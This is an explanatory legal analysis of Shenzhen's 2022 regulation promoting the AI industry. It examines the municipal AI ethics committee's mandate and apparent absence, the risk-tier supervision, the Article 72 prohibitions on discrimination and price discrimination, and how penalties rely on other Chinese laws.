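# Shenzhen's 2022 AI regulation: the ethics committee, prohibited practices and ethics review

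## What the Regulation is and how its governance chapter works

The Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen Special Economic Zone (深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例, "the Regulation") are a local law of Shenzhen, the southern Chinese city where Tencent and Huawei have their headquarters. The Standing Committee of the city's People's Congress, its legislature, adopted the Regulation on 30 August 2022 and published it on 5 September, and it took effect on 1 November. Most of its 73 articles support the AI industry with money, data, computing power and customers. Chapter 6, on governance, requires the city government to set up an AI ethics committee. It also requires those who develop or use AI to review its ethical risks, and lists practices they are prohibited from engaging in.

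*Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022) is an English translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It includes the official interpretation, a commentary on the reasons for the law and its main contents.

### Legal rank, and why a city went first

Shenzhen became one of China's first special economic zones in 1980, as a place to try out market reforms. In 1992 the national legislature gave the city the power to pass laws for its zone. An ordinary city regulation may not conflict with national law, but China's Legislation Law allows a special economic zone regulation to vary national rules, provided that it keeps to the constitution and the basic principles of national laws and administrative regulations. A zone regulation applies only inside the zone.

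Article 1 shows that Shenzhen used its legislative power as a special economic zone. In the Chinese text, Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022), the Regulation is based on the "basic principles" (基本原则) of national laws and administrative regulations. CSET's English version omits that phrase. A draft zone regulation on foreign investment, Shenzhen Justice Bureau's *深圳经济特区外商投资条例（征求意见稿）*, opens with the same formula, while Shanghai's AI regulation, an ordinary local law, is based on the laws and administrative regulations themselves. Zone regulations have more legal freedom than ordinary local laws, but the governance chapter makes little visible use of it. Article 65 ties the ethics committee to national rules on AI governance, and Article 72 leaves penalties to the Civil Code and to existing legislation on security, personal information and consumers.

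Shenzhen made its own AI law because of an instruction from the central authorities. In October 2020 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a reform plan for Shenzhen covering 2020 to 2025. According to the official interpretation, the plan requires the city to take the lead in exploring the emerging fields of AI, self-driving vehicles, big data, biotechnology, health and information services. Several bills followed. Caixin's *Shenzhen Pushes Forward Legislation on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reported the second reading of what would be the country's first legislation on self-driving vehicles, and Guo's *China's hi-tech hub Shenzhen looks at legislation for digital economy* described the city's adoption of a law on data use.

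Another reason, according to the interpretation, is that China had no national legislation devoted to the AI industry. National lawmakers have been slow to fill that gap. For 2026, they promised to step up research on AI-related legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions*.

### From the 2021 draft to the 2022 text

City policymakers submitted a draft to the legislature on 28 June 2021 (China Briefing, *Artificial Intelligence in China*). The Standing Committee took public comments from 14 to 30 July (China Justice Observer, *Shenzhen to Issue China's First Local Regulations on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). The Regulation was adopted fourteen months after the draft was submitted.

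*Shenzhen*, a notice from the legal information service DataGuidance, lists the ethics committee among the draft regulation's main features, with the task of strengthening the regulation, guidance and coordination of AI ethics. The draft also included trials of low-risk products, and the final text kept both the committee and the trials.

According to a DataGuidance overview, the "Shenzhen AI Regulations" require organisations to assess ethical risk and to create posts for it or hire professional assessors. The assessment should cover, among other questions, whether a system's behaviour could go beyond a pre-set, understandable and controllable scope, whether people could misuse it, and whether its judgements about particular groups would be unfair. None of these details are in the adopted text. They probably come from the draft, and if so, the legislature cut the most concrete part of the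 review duty. Article 72 as adopted names the interests to protect (national interests, public security, commercial order and personal rights) but gives no method for assessing the risk to them.

The definition of AI also changed. The draft, in China Justice Observer's English version, described AI as an ability to research and develop theories, methods, technologies and applications that imitate and extend human intelligence. Article 2 of the adopted Regulation defines it as the use of computers or computer-controlled devices to simulate, extend or expand human intelligence, through methods such as perceiving an environment, acquiring knowledge and deduction.

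The definition is broad. It does not depend on whether a system learns from data, how autonomous it is or how large its model is, and the word "deduction" suggests that a program of hand-written rules could qualify as well as a neural network. In *What To Know About China's New AI Regulations*, the lawyers Schildkraut and Zhang (2023) found the definition similar to Shanghai's and broadly in line with that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They warned that in borderline cases such differences in wording can still determine which legal duties apply to a technology.

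### Was it China's first?

According to the official interpretation, the Regulation is China's first special legislation for the AI industry. Shenzhen Daily, the city's English-language newspaper, printed the claim a week after adoption in *Legislation allows city to pilot AI products and services* (2022) and repeated it on 2 November in *Sets of regulations take effect* (2022).

By then Shanghai's own regulation was in force. The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence* (2022) were adopted on 22 September, 23 days after Shenzhen's vote, but the final article of the Chinese text, *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* (2022), put them into effect on 1 October, a month before Shenzhen's.

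Some accounts describe Shanghai as first without mentioning Shenzhen. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation* (2025), for instance, quotes a description of Shanghai as the first province to pass a law focused on private-sector AI development. Both claims can be true, because Shanghai has the rank of a province and Shenzhen does not.

### Sixty-two articles before governance begins

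The official interpretation sums up the content as "comprehensive promotion and reasonable and necessary regulation". The distribution of articles fits that order of priorities.

| Chapter | Articles | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General provisions | 1–12 | Definitions, responsible departments, planning, standards, statistics |
| 2. Research and development | 13–25 | Public funding, laboratories, project management, commercial use of results |
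| 3. Infrastructure | 26–36 | Networks, data centres, public data, computing, testing |
| 4. Applications | 37–46 | Use in government, health, industry and finance; pilot trials |
| 5. Promotion and assurance | 47–62 | Land, talent, investment, insurance, intellectual property |
| 6. Governance principles and measures | 63–72 | Ethics committee, risk tiers, duties of companies, prohibited practices |
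| 7. Supplementary provisions | 73 | Date of entry into force |

The chapters before Chapter 6 also mention ethics, usually as a condition or a service attached to promotion. Article 12 makes respect for ethical norms a condition for spreading AI products. Under Article 36, the city promotes testing platforms that offer ethical risk assessment alongside functional and security tests. Article 46 encourages hospitals to recognise one another's ethics reviews of medical device trials, with the stated aim of making trials of AI devices more efficient.

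### Principles and shared roles

Chapter 6 opens with Article 63, which sets out eight principles for governing the AI industry. Governance should be harmonious and friendly, fair, and inclusive in the way it shares benefits. It should respect privacy, keep AI secure and under control, and involve shared responsibility and open collaboration. It should also be "agile", meaning quick to adapt. The official interpretation describes the principles as internationally recognised, but a nearer source is the national AI governance principles that a government expert committee issued in 2019, which have the same eight headings. The Regulation defines none of the principles. They also apply to the governance of the industry as a whole, so it is hard to see how a company could breach Article 63 by itself. Privacy and fairness become enforceable only through the prohibitions in Article 72.

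Article 64 divides governance among four parties: government makes rules, industry bodies regulate their members, companies govern themselves, and society supervises. Later articles describe these roles in uneven detail. Under Article 68, industry bodies must urge their members to compete lawfully, and the city encourages these bodies to help write standards and design guidelines.

Companies have firmer duties under Article 69, which requires every AI enterprise to write compliance with ethical and security norms into its professional code, and to include ethical risk and the law in the training of its AI staff. The article sets no syllabus or frequency for this training, so a single presentation might well be enough, and it sets no penalty for breaching either duty. Its second paragraph only encourages companies to use technical means against ethical and compliance risks, including what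 CSET translates as "technological confrontation" (技术对抗), which probably means adversarial techniques.

Under Article 70, the city encourages and supports organisations and individuals in monitoring AI research and use, and in reporting violations to the industry bureau (Shenzhen's Bureau of Industry and Information Technology) or to industry bodies. An engineer could, for example, report an employer for shipping a product that discriminates against some of its users. The article does not oblige the bureau to investigate or to reply within a set period, and it does not protect the engineer from dismissal. Other laws may provide some of these safeguards.

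The choice of recipient is also awkward because Article 6 makes the same bureau responsible for developing the AI industry. Article 62 requires the bureau to publish a yearly report on the industry plan's progress, but Chapter 6 contains no matching duty to report on complaints or compliance with ethical norms.

### Norms without a text

Several of these duties depend on "ethical and security norms" (伦理安全规范), the standards of conduct that AI developers and users must follow. CSET sometimes translates this as "ethical safety norms", because 安全 means both safety and security. The term appears in Articles 12, 61, 65, 69, 70 and 72, but the Regulation doesn't set out what the norms contain. It leaves that to the ethics committee, whose duties under Article 65 include working on formulating them.

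From 1 November 2022, the Regulation required companies to train staff in ethical norms and invited the public to report violations, but it did not set out the norms themselves. Schildkraut and Zhang expected non-binding national guidance to inform the missing details, including the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, which the national expert committee issued in September 2021. The official interpretation of the Regulation also cites that document.

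That document gives some idea of what Shenzhen's norms might look like. *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (National New Generation AI Governance Specialist Committee, 2024) lists its six basic requirements: advance human welfare, promote fairness, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen responsibility, and improve ethical literacy. A further 18 requirements apply to managing, developing, supplying and using AI. A cautious Shenzhen company could reasonably base its training on these, but it is less certain that this would satisfy Article 69, since the Regulation does not name the national document as the standard.

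### The risk tiers of Article 66

Article 66 requires the city government and its departments to supervise AI applications according to their risk level, the setting in which people use them and how far their effects reach. They supervise high-risk applications through assessment in advance and risk warning (事前评估和风险预警), and medium-risk and low-risk applications through disclosure in advance and tracking afterwards (事前披露和事后跟踪). This is the closest the Regulation comes to a licensing system, though it stops well short of one.

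The article does not specify what makes an application high-risk, who carries out the assessment, whether a bad result blocks a launch, or to whom a company must disclose a lower-risk product. Under its last paragraph, the city government is to write separate measures for grading and classifying AI applications.

A hospital might want software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Most people would consider this high-risk, in which case Article 66 calls for an assessment before use. But without the grading measures, the hospital cannot tell from the Regulation whether its software counts as high-risk or what the assessment must contain.

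The permissive side of the Regulation also depends on the missing grading measures. Article 44 allows pilot trials of low-risk products that meet advanced international standards where no national or local standard exists, except in areas involving national security, the public interest or personal safety. Article 66 treats low-risk and medium-risk applications alike, but only low-risk ones qualify under Article 44. The grading measures would therefore have to distinguish high risk from medium and medium from low.

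Shanghai's regulation similarly leaves the specifics to the city government. Its Article 65 puts high-risk products on a list and subjects them to a compliance review, and prescribes disclosure in advance and control afterwards for the rest. Schildkraut and Zhang, writing about both cities in April 2023, wrote that high-risk products would apparently need a compliance review before reaching the market. That matches Shanghai's wording, but Shenzhen's text requires assessment and warning, and it is unclear whether the city could refuse a product on that basis.

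Shenzhen does not appear to have issued the measures. As of December 2026, four years after the Regulation took effect, there is no public sign of them, although they may exist unpublished or under another title. The city also could not have adopted a finished national scheme, because a national standard for grading the security of AI applications was only released as a draft for comment in July 2026, according to China Briefing.

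The promotional chapters have been used more. Qianhai Authority's *关于支持人工智能高质量发展高水平应用的若干措施* (2024) cites the Regulation as a basis for subsidies in Qianhai, a development zone within Shenzhen. These include a rent subsidy of 60 yuan per square metre a month for 36 months, up to 3 million yuan a year for each company. Shenzhen Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *深圳市工业和信息化局打造人工智能先锋城市项目扶持计划操作规程* (2026), which sets out revised rules for AI project funding, copies the Regulation's Article 2 definition of AI word for word.

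## The municipal AI ethics committee: its mandate and its public record

Article 65 of Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022) requires the city to set up an AI ethics committee, lists the committee's duties and gives its daily work to the industry bureau. The accompanying official interpretation calls the committee a "dedicated AI governance institution", but its powers on paper are weaker than that description suggests. As of December 2026, there is no public record that the city has set it up.

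### Five duties and a catch-all

Most of the committee's work is guidance. Its first duty is to work on the ethical and security norms that the Regulation leaves undefined. The Chinese phrase for this duty (研究制定) is a common official expression for drawing up a document, although CSET's wording, "research the formulation of", makes it sound like a study project. Article 65 leaves open whether the committee could issue the norms in its own name or would need the city government's approval.

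The second duty is to build a system for managing the norms and to guide how people write and apply them. This implies that people outside the committee would write norms too. If Shenzhen's robot makers agreed on a code for cameras in home robots, for example, the committee could compare it with the city's norms and suggest changes, though Article 65 would not oblige the robot makers to accept them.

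The committee's fourth duty is to publish practice guides, white papers and collections of "excellent" company cases, so that different types of AI companies can build their own systems for governing ethics and security. A small company without compliance staff would probably get more from these than from the norms. But the collections are meant to include only good examples, and the committee has no duty to publish failures or the results of its assessments.

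The committee's third duty, analysing how data and algorithms affect information rights, social ethics and employment, is closer to advice. Article 65 does not specify who should receive the analysis or require anyone to act on it. The work overlaps with Article 67, under which the city's science and technology departments run "social experiments" on how AI changes people's behaviour, incomes and jobs. The same article requires the industry bureau and other departments to study AI's wider effects on the economy and society. The Regulation does not connect either task to the committee.

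China Briefing wrote that the committee proposed in the 2021 draft would safeguard residents' data privacy rights. Under the adopted text, the committee only analyses AI's effects on those rights. The text gives residents no right to a hearing or a decision from the committee if a company misuses their data.

Only the fifth duty gives the committee a supervisory role, which is to assess and supervise how AI enterprises in the city carry out the norms. This covers fewer organisations than Article 72, which applies to anyone engaged in AI research or use. A public hospital or a police department is not an AI enterprise in the ordinary sense, so the committee would have no clear mandate to supervise its use of AI, although Article 38 requires the city's public bodies to lead in adopting the technology. It is less clear whether a bank that scores loan applicants with bought-in software is an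 AI enterprise. The Regulation doesn't define the term, but Article 3 defines the AI industry broadly enough to include related industries that grow out of AI applications.

The workload would be large even on a narrow definition. South China Morning Post's *Shenzhen aims to be China's artificial intelligence hub* reported that the city had over 1,300 AI-related firms in 2022, citing the local industry association, and the city's target for 2026 is more than 3,000. A committee of part-time experts could examine only a small sample of these firms each year, and Article 65 gives no method for choosing which.

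The sixth clause allows for "other proper activities". This gives the committee some flexibility, but the wording is too vague to grant it the power to punish.

### What Article 65 leaves out

Article 65 does not specify how many members the committee has, who appoints them, how long they serve or what they must know. It does not require any of them to come from outside government or to step aside when the committee discusses a company that employs or funds them. There is no rule on how often the committee meets, how it reaches decisions or whether a company can answer criticism before the committee adopts it.

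The legislature also set no deadline for setting up the committee, though it did set one for the industry bureau's yearly progress report, which is due in the first half of each year. Unlike Article 66, which calls for separate rules on risk grades, Article 65 calls for none on the committee. The government could still settle membership and procedure through an ordinary notice, which would be a normal way to set up such a body.

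The committee's lack of enforcement powers is harder to fix with a notice. Suppose the committee found that a home robot was storing video from its owners' bedrooms without their consent. It could conclude that the manufacturer was not following the norms and press it to change the product. Under the text of Article 65, the committee could not fine the company or order it to stop selling the robot. Any penalty would have to come from the authorities that enforce the existing laws Article 72 refers to, acting under those laws. Article 65 does not require the committee to pass its findings to those authorities, or the authorities to respond.

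The committee also has no power to approve a project before it starts, unlike an in-house ethics committee, which reviews its own institution's projects. Developers do not need the municipal committee's permission to train a model or launch a product.

### "In accordance with" national rules

Article 65 requires the city to set up the committee in accordance with "relevant national regulations on AI governance" but does not name any. The Chinese word for "regulations" (规定) can cover many kinds of official provisions.

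In August 2022 the phrase had little to refer to. The 2021 ethical norms of the National New Generation AI Governance Specialist Committee were guidance on conduct rather than a plan for city committees. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) traces the later steps: a national policy document on science and technology ethics in 2022, trial review measures for all fields in 2023 and trial measures for AI in April 2026.

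The condition most likely means that the committee must follow whatever national rules exist at the time. If so, the city could have founded it in 2022 and adjusted its work as new rules arrived. A cautious official might instead read the condition as a reason to wait until the national government had explained what a local committee should do. The wording of Article 65 counts against waiting, because the city government "shall" establish the committee. But there is no deadline, so it is difficult to say when a delay becomes a breach.

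### Why the industry bureau?

Under the last sentence of Article 65, the industry bureau handles the committee's daily work. This normally means acting as its secretariat by arranging meetings, drafting papers and dealing with companies. It does not make the bureau the committee's chair. But Article 65 does not list any members, so the bureau is the only organisation the Regulation attaches to the committee. A secretariat that drafts the papers can also greatly influence what the members see.

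The same bureau has many promotional tasks. It drafts the city's plan for the AI industry, funds companies that upgrade their equipment with AI, and publishes lists of places where suppliers could deploy their products. Article 61 also requires it, with other departments, to publicise the industry's achievements and guide public opinion about AI.

Judging by the text, this creates a conflict of interest, because a department responsible for growing an industry has reason to avoid findings that would slow the industry down or embarrass its most successful companies. There is no known published criticism of Shenzhen's arrangement on this ground.

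Under the bureau's 2026 funding rules, a company that makes humanoid robots or robot dogs can receive 5% of a product's yearly sales as a reward, up to 3 million yuan, if those sales reach 20 million yuan. Jason Millar, who holds a Canadian research chair in the ethical engineering of robotics and AI, discussed the ethical problems such robots raise with Zheng (2026) in *APEC技术向善研讨会在深举办，热议AI伦理问题解决之道*, a news report on an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) workshop in Shenzhen. He warned that home robots bring cameras and microphones into private rooms, and that a friendly robot can win people's trust while serving a hidden purpose. If the committee assessed such a company, bureau staff might have to draft a critical report on a product whose sales the bureau was rewarding.

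The organisation of the Shenzhen Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau does not suggest that the two roles are separate. Its budget document, *2026年深圳市工业和信息化局（本级）部门预算* (2026), lists 16 divisions, including one for AI industry development but none with ethics in its name. Staff in another division, such as the one for policy and regulation, could do the committee's work, but there is no sign of which division has the job.

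There is also a reasonable case for the arrangement, though it too rests mostly on a reading of the text. The bureau deals with AI companies regularly and should understand their products better than a general regulator would. Article 6 names 19 other departments with some responsibility for AI, so a single lead department could spare companies from conflicting instructions. According to the official interpretation, the committee should strengthen the "overall planning" and coordination of AI ethics, which gives this point some support.

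The bureau also has money, which can help it change what companies do. Its funding rules already require applicants with ethically sensitive projects to follow national law and ethics policy and to submit the relevant documents. Millar, who was not discussing Shenzhen's committee, argued that governments can use incentives to improve how companies develop technology. An academic committee would have no subsidies to withhold. The bureau's national counterpart, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, issued the April 2026 measures with nine other agencies.

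These advantages matter most for guidance, because officials who know an industry well can write practical guides for it, and some sympathy for companies does limited harm there. The conflict is more serious when the committee assesses and supervises companies. Outside members, a rule that members step aside when they have a conflict of interest, and published assessments would reduce the problem, but Article 65 requires none of them.

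### Searching for the committee

Chinese-language searches found no notice founding the committee and no list of its members. There is also no public record of a meeting, guide, white paper, case collection or company assessment in its name. A search for any inspection by the city's legislature that might have checked whether the government had carried out Article 65 also found no evidence of the committee.

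The city's main AI plan for 2025 and 2026 does not mention the ethics committee. The industry bureau issued the plan on 3 March 2025, and the electronics news site Laoyaoba (2025) published its text. Each of the plan's 18 measures lists the departments responsible, and the committee is not among them. The plan comes closest to AI ethics at the end of a measure on trade fairs, forums and competitions, which calls for "AI for good", help with registering large models and more awareness of compliance.

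The bureau's 2026 funding rules don't mention the committee either, though their clause on ethically sensitive projects was an obvious place to require, for instance, the committee's opinion before the bureau paid a large subsidy. The bureau wrote the rules and was handling the committee's daily work, so it is very unlikely to have overlooked it.

The bureau readily publishes its work on AI. In October 2024, Luo and Chen (2024) reported in *Shenzhen, China's AI Pioneer* on a bureau action plan with 22 measures in six areas, including smart driving and cross-border data. Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen Action Plan for Building a Pioneer AI OPC Entrepreneurship Ecosystem (2026-2027)* (2026) covers the bureau's plan for one-person AI companies, which aims for more than ten communities of such businesses by the end of 2027. In February 2026, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported another bureau plan,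 on AI in advanced manufacturing.

The committee may still exist. The city could have appointed it through an internal notice, or dealt with AI under its broader 2024 science and technology ethics plan. The bureau's annual progress reports might also mention it.

The lack of publications is stronger evidence than the lack of a founding notice, because a city can appoint a committee without announcing it, but guides and white papers are of no use to companies that cannot find them. Similarly, companies cannot be expected to follow the committee's norms without seeing them. If the committee exists, it has probably not started publishing in its own name.

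The APEC workshop that Zheng covered, held in Qianhai from 8 to 10 July 2026, released a "Tech for Good" Shenzhen initiative and a guide combining model cases with recommended actions. These resemble the guides and case collections that Article 65 calls on the municipal committee to produce. They are not evidence that the committee is active, because they came from an APEC event and Zheng does not mention it.

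### Shanghai's expert committee

Article 66 of the *Shanghai Regulations on Promoting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Industry* (Shanghai Municipal People's Congress, 2022) also establishes an AI ethics expert committee and gives it six duties. The committee has a similar name to Shenzhen's but rather different duties.

| | Shenzhen, Article 65 | Shanghai, Article 66 |
|---|---|---|
| Norms | Works on norms and guides how others write and apply them | Organises the writing of ethical guidelines |
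| Research and advice | Analyses effects on information rights, social ethics and jobs | Guides research on ethical theory and advises government departments |
| Risk assessment | No separate duty to assess applications | Assesses AI applications in key areas such as health and public safety |
| Companies | Assesses and supervises compliance with norms | Encourages companies to set up ethics governance |
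| Public education | Not among the listed duties | Runs education and publicity on AI ethics |
| Daily work | Industry bureau | No department named |

Shanghai's committee is closer to an advisory panel. It has no general duty to supervise companies, but it can examine an application and its risks directly. For example, it could assess how the triage software described earlier worked in the hospital. Shenzhen's committee could assess the company that made the software, but would have no clear mandate to examine how the hospital used it.

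The Chinese text of Shanghai's regulation is as brief as Shenzhen's on membership, procedure and powers. The word "expert" in the committee's title suggests who should sit on it, but Article 66 gives no other detail about membership. Article 7 requires the members of a separate AI strategy committee to be experts from universities, research institutes, companies and other organisations, but Shanghai's legislators did not write a similar rule for the ethics committee.

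Shanghai's regulation also avoids tying the ethics committee to the department that promotes the industry. Article 6 makes the city's economy and informatisation department the lead for AI, but gives the science and technology department a role in governing the technology. Either department, or neither, could support the committee, so it could be more independent than Shenzhen's, though the regulation does not guarantee this.

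Searches find no founding notice for Shanghai's ethics committee either, although the city has publicised other expert bodies on AI. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization announced a committee on AI security on the day it was founded, and named its director and a deputy director (*Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee was established*, 2019). The commission also reported on a meeting of the city's AI strategy committee that a vice mayor attended (*The Special Meeting of Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Strategy Consulting Expert Committee*, 2022). Both events predate the 2022 regulation, and neither committee is the one in Article 66.

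An international action plan on AI ethics was released at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, but Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) credits the national industry ministry and other unnamed parties with guiding it. Shanghai's own ethics committee is no more visible than Shenzhen's, even though Shanghai's regulation gave it no host department. Shenzhen's choice of the industry bureau as host is therefore unlikely to fully explain its committee's missing record.

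## Prohibited practices, personal information and algorithmic discrimination

The prohibitions in Article 72 do not depend on the ethics committee. The authorities that enforce existing laws can act without waiting for the committee to write its norms. The official interpretation, in CSET's translation, calls the prohibitions a "behavior bottom line". Article 72 forbids anyone engaged in AI research or use to:

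1. provide products or services that endanger national security or the public interest;
2. infringe people's privacy or their rights in their personal information;
3. provide products or services that harm physical or mental health;
4. discriminate against users because of race, sex, nationality, ethnicity, religious belief and the like;
5. use algorithms to discriminate on price, defraud consumers or harm them in similar ways, based on users' habits, preferences or ability to pay;
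6. use deep synthesis (software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video) for prohibited acts;
7. do anything else that violates relevant laws, regulations and ethical and security norms.

### Prohibitions that depend on other laws

The bans on discriminating against users and on price discrimination are detailed enough for a company to check a product against them. Most of the other bans rely on another law to define what they prohibit.

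The privacy ban largely repeats Article 2 of China's main privacy statute, which already forbids anyone to infringe people's rights in their personal information (*Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China*, translated by Stanford University's DigiChina project, 2021).

The health ban in Article 72 does not specify how much harm is enough to violate it, so it is unclear whether it covers, for example, a video app that keeps teenagers awake until three in the morning. National rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, are more specific. Article 8 of DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) forbids algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

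The deep synthesis ban is circular because it names no prohibited acts. A fraudster who clones a relative's voice to ask for money breaches it only because fraud is already illegal. National rules supplied some of the missing detail from 10 January 2023, ten weeks after the Regulation took effect. In the version held by AGORA, a database of AI laws, the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) require providers to label synthetic voices, faces and realistic scenes that might mislead the public. If a tool can edit a real person's face or voice, its provider must prompt users to notify that person and obtain consent. But Article 22 leaves penalties to other laws, as the Regulation does.

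CSET's translation of the catch-all at the end forbids acts that violate laws and regulations "or" ethical and security norms, but the Chinese text has 和, which normally means "and". If an act must violate both, the clause adds nothing to existing law. If violating the norms alone is enough, the clause could forbid conduct that is otherwise legal, but companies cannot know what it forbids until the city publishes the norms.

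### Which grounds of discrimination?

In Chinese, the list of five grounds in the discrimination ban ends in 等, "and the like". CSET's translation omits the word there, although it translates it as "or other behaviors" in the next item, on prices. AGORA's English version, *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Promoting the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022), also omits it. Anyone who relies on either translation would conclude that the list is complete. 等 can occasionally end a complete list, but here it is usually read to mean that the five grounds are examples. Disability or age could then also count, though the Regulation gives no test for which other grounds are similar enough.

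The ban is also unclear about indirect discrimination. A lending model may never receive an applicant's ethnicity but still reject most applicants from a county where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. Article 72 forbids discrimination "because of" (因) a ground. A court could read this as covering only models that use ethnicity directly, or as also covering models that produce the same result indirectly.

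Even so, the ban goes further than the national rules on recommendation algorithms by naming forms of discrimination that those rules leave out. The draft of the national rules barred "discriminatory or biased user tags", the labels that a service attaches to people to choose what to show them. According to the editor's note in DigiChina's translation, the final version removed that language. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires automated decisions to be fair but lists no grounds of discrimination.

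### De-identified data is still personal data

Article 33 requires AI developers and users to de-identify (去标识化) lawfully obtained personal data before passing it to others, unless a law or regulation provides otherwise. CSET translates the term as "anonymize". AGORA's version uses "shall be anonymous", which, read literally, applies to the organisations rather than the data.

Article 73 of the Personal Information Protection Law distinguishes de-identified data, which cannot identify a particular person without additional information, from anonymised data, which cannot identify a person at all and cannot be restored. A shop that replaces its customers' names with random codes but keeps a file matching codes to names has de-identified its records. Deleting the file might not anonymise them, because a birth date, a postcode and a few unusual purchases can be enough to identify someone.

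Under Article 4 of the same law, anonymised data is not personal information, so the law's rules on consent and use do not apply to it, but de-identified data remains personal information. CSET's wording therefore makes the duty in Article 33 look stricter than it is, and could lead a company to believe that privacy law does not cover data it has shared under that article.

Article 26 of Shenzhen's data regulation, in force since January 2022, already required companies to de-identify personal data before passing it on. According to the Shenzhen Municipal Justice Bureau's *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone On Data* (2023), Article 27 allows exceptions, including when the person consents. Other laws and regulations override Article 33, so these exceptions probably apply to its duty too.

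### Explaining algorithms to the public

Article 71 requires providers of AI products and services to explain their algorithms in a way that helps the public understand them when the algorithms are used in public decision-making or in business that affects the public interest. This requirement applies in many settings because other articles of the Regulation promote AI in the courts, tax administration and policing.

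Article 71 does not define the public interest. A water company's pricing model presumably affects it, but it is unclear whether a food delivery app's does. The article also does not specify what an explanation must contain. A company that sells the city software for ranking families waiting for public housing might satisfy it by publishing a paragraph that names the factors the software considers, or by publishing their weights and the error rate. The article sets no time or place for publication and has no rule on trade secrets. The duty falls on the provider, so it is unclear whether the housing department must explain anything if it only bought the software.

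National law gives individuals clearer rights. Under Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects their rights, and can refuse a decision made by automated means alone. Article 16 of the recommendation rules requires online services to publish the basic principles, purposes and main workings of their algorithms.

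Article 71 adds the most where neither of these applies. Suppose the city uses a model to decide which roads to repair first, based on traffic counts and photographs of the surface. The model makes no decisions about individuals and recommends nothing to users online, but its developer would still owe the public an explanation. Residents would have difficulty enforcing this duty, because Article 71 has no penalty or complaint procedure.

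### Penalties come from other laws

Article 72 sets no fines. Its last paragraph lists the laws under which penalties can be imposed, namely the Civil Code and the laws on national security, personal information and consumer protection. In Chinese, this list also ends in 等 ("etc."), which CSET's translation again omits, so authorities could probably use other laws, such as those on prices or employment.

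The liability clause applies to anyone who breaches "the preceding paragraph" (前款), which lists the prohibitions. The duty to carry out an ethics review is in the paragraph before that list, so the clause does not directly cover it. An authority might argue that skipping the review violates this regulation and so falls under the catch-all prohibition, but it would still need another law with a suitable penalty.

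| Source of penalty | Conduct | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law, Art. 66 | Unlawful handling of personal information | Correction order and loss of unlawful income; up to 1 million yuan if the company refuses to correct |
| The same article, grave cases | As above | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue; possible suspension of business |
| Shenzhen data regulation, Art. 95 | Unjustified differential treatment of customers | Correction order and loss of illegal income; 50,000–500,000 yuan if the company refuses to correct |
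| The same article, serious cases | As above | Up to 5% of the previous year's turnover, with a ceiling of 50 million yuan |
| Recommendation rules, Art. 31 | Failure to explain algorithms or offer an opt-out, among others | Warning; 10,000–100,000 yuan if the company refuses to correct or the case is grave, unless another law sets a penalty |
| Recommendation rules, Art. 32 | Unreasonable price differences, among others | Left to other laws |
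| Deep synthesis rules, Art. 22 | Any breach | Left to other laws, with heavier penalties for serious consequences |

For a large company, the cap on fines matters more than the percentage of revenue used to calculate them. A platform with yearly revenue of 10 billion yuan could face a fine of 500 million yuan under the national privacy law but at most 50 million under Shenzhen's data regulation. The city cannot impose the larger fine, because Article 66 of the national law reserves grave cases for authorities at provincial level or above. For breaches of its rules on personal data, Shenzhen's regulation refers to the national privacy law.

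People who suffer harm can also sue. Under Article 69 of the privacy law, a company that infringes someone's personal information rights and causes harm must pay compensation unless it proves it was not at fault. If the violation affects many people, Article 70 allows prosecutors and designated consumer organisations to bring the case.

The ban on discriminating against users is the hardest to match with a penalty, because none of the laws listed in Article 72 deals specifically with discrimination. If an AI system makes decisions from personal data, an authority could rely on the fairness requirement in the privacy law. Otherwise, the victim might have only a civil claim.

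### A loyal customer's hotel price

A travel app quotes a regular customer 900 yuan for a hotel room and a new customer 750 yuan for the same room, night and terms. In China this is called "big data discrimination". If the app raises the regular customer's price because past bookings show that the customer rarely compares offers, it breaches Article 72's ban on algorithmic price discrimination.

The app's best defence would be that 750 yuan was a welcome offer. Article 69 of the data regulation allows promotions for new users within a reasonable period, and random offers under fair rules. Article 72 makes no such exceptions, but the legislature probably did not mean to outlaw ordinary welcome discounts, which it had expressly allowed a year earlier.

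National law already banned algorithmic price discrimination when Shenzhen adopted the Regulation. Article 24 of the privacy law bans unreasonable price differences made through automated decisions, and Article 21 of the recommendation rules bans those based on consumers' preferences or habits. Two newer sets of national rules also address the practice. *China tightens oversight of online platform rules, curbs price discrimination* (Xin) describes a ban in rules on how platforms write and apply their operating policies. Rules on platform pricing followed on 10 April 2026, and *China prepares for new online platform price rules* (Zhang, 2026) reported that three national agencies had urged platforms to improve their compliance before that date.

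The pricing rules forbid charging people different prices based on, among other things, their willingness and ability to pay, preferences and habits. According to the law firm Allen & Gledhill's summary, *China’s new internet platform pricing rules* (2026), the ban applies only where the pricing is not adequately transparent to the consumer. Article 72 has no such condition, so an app that openly told frequent customers they would pay more might comply with the pricing rules and still breach the Regulation. The Regulation adds at most this extra coverage, and any fine would still have to come from another law, most likely Article 95 of the data regulation.

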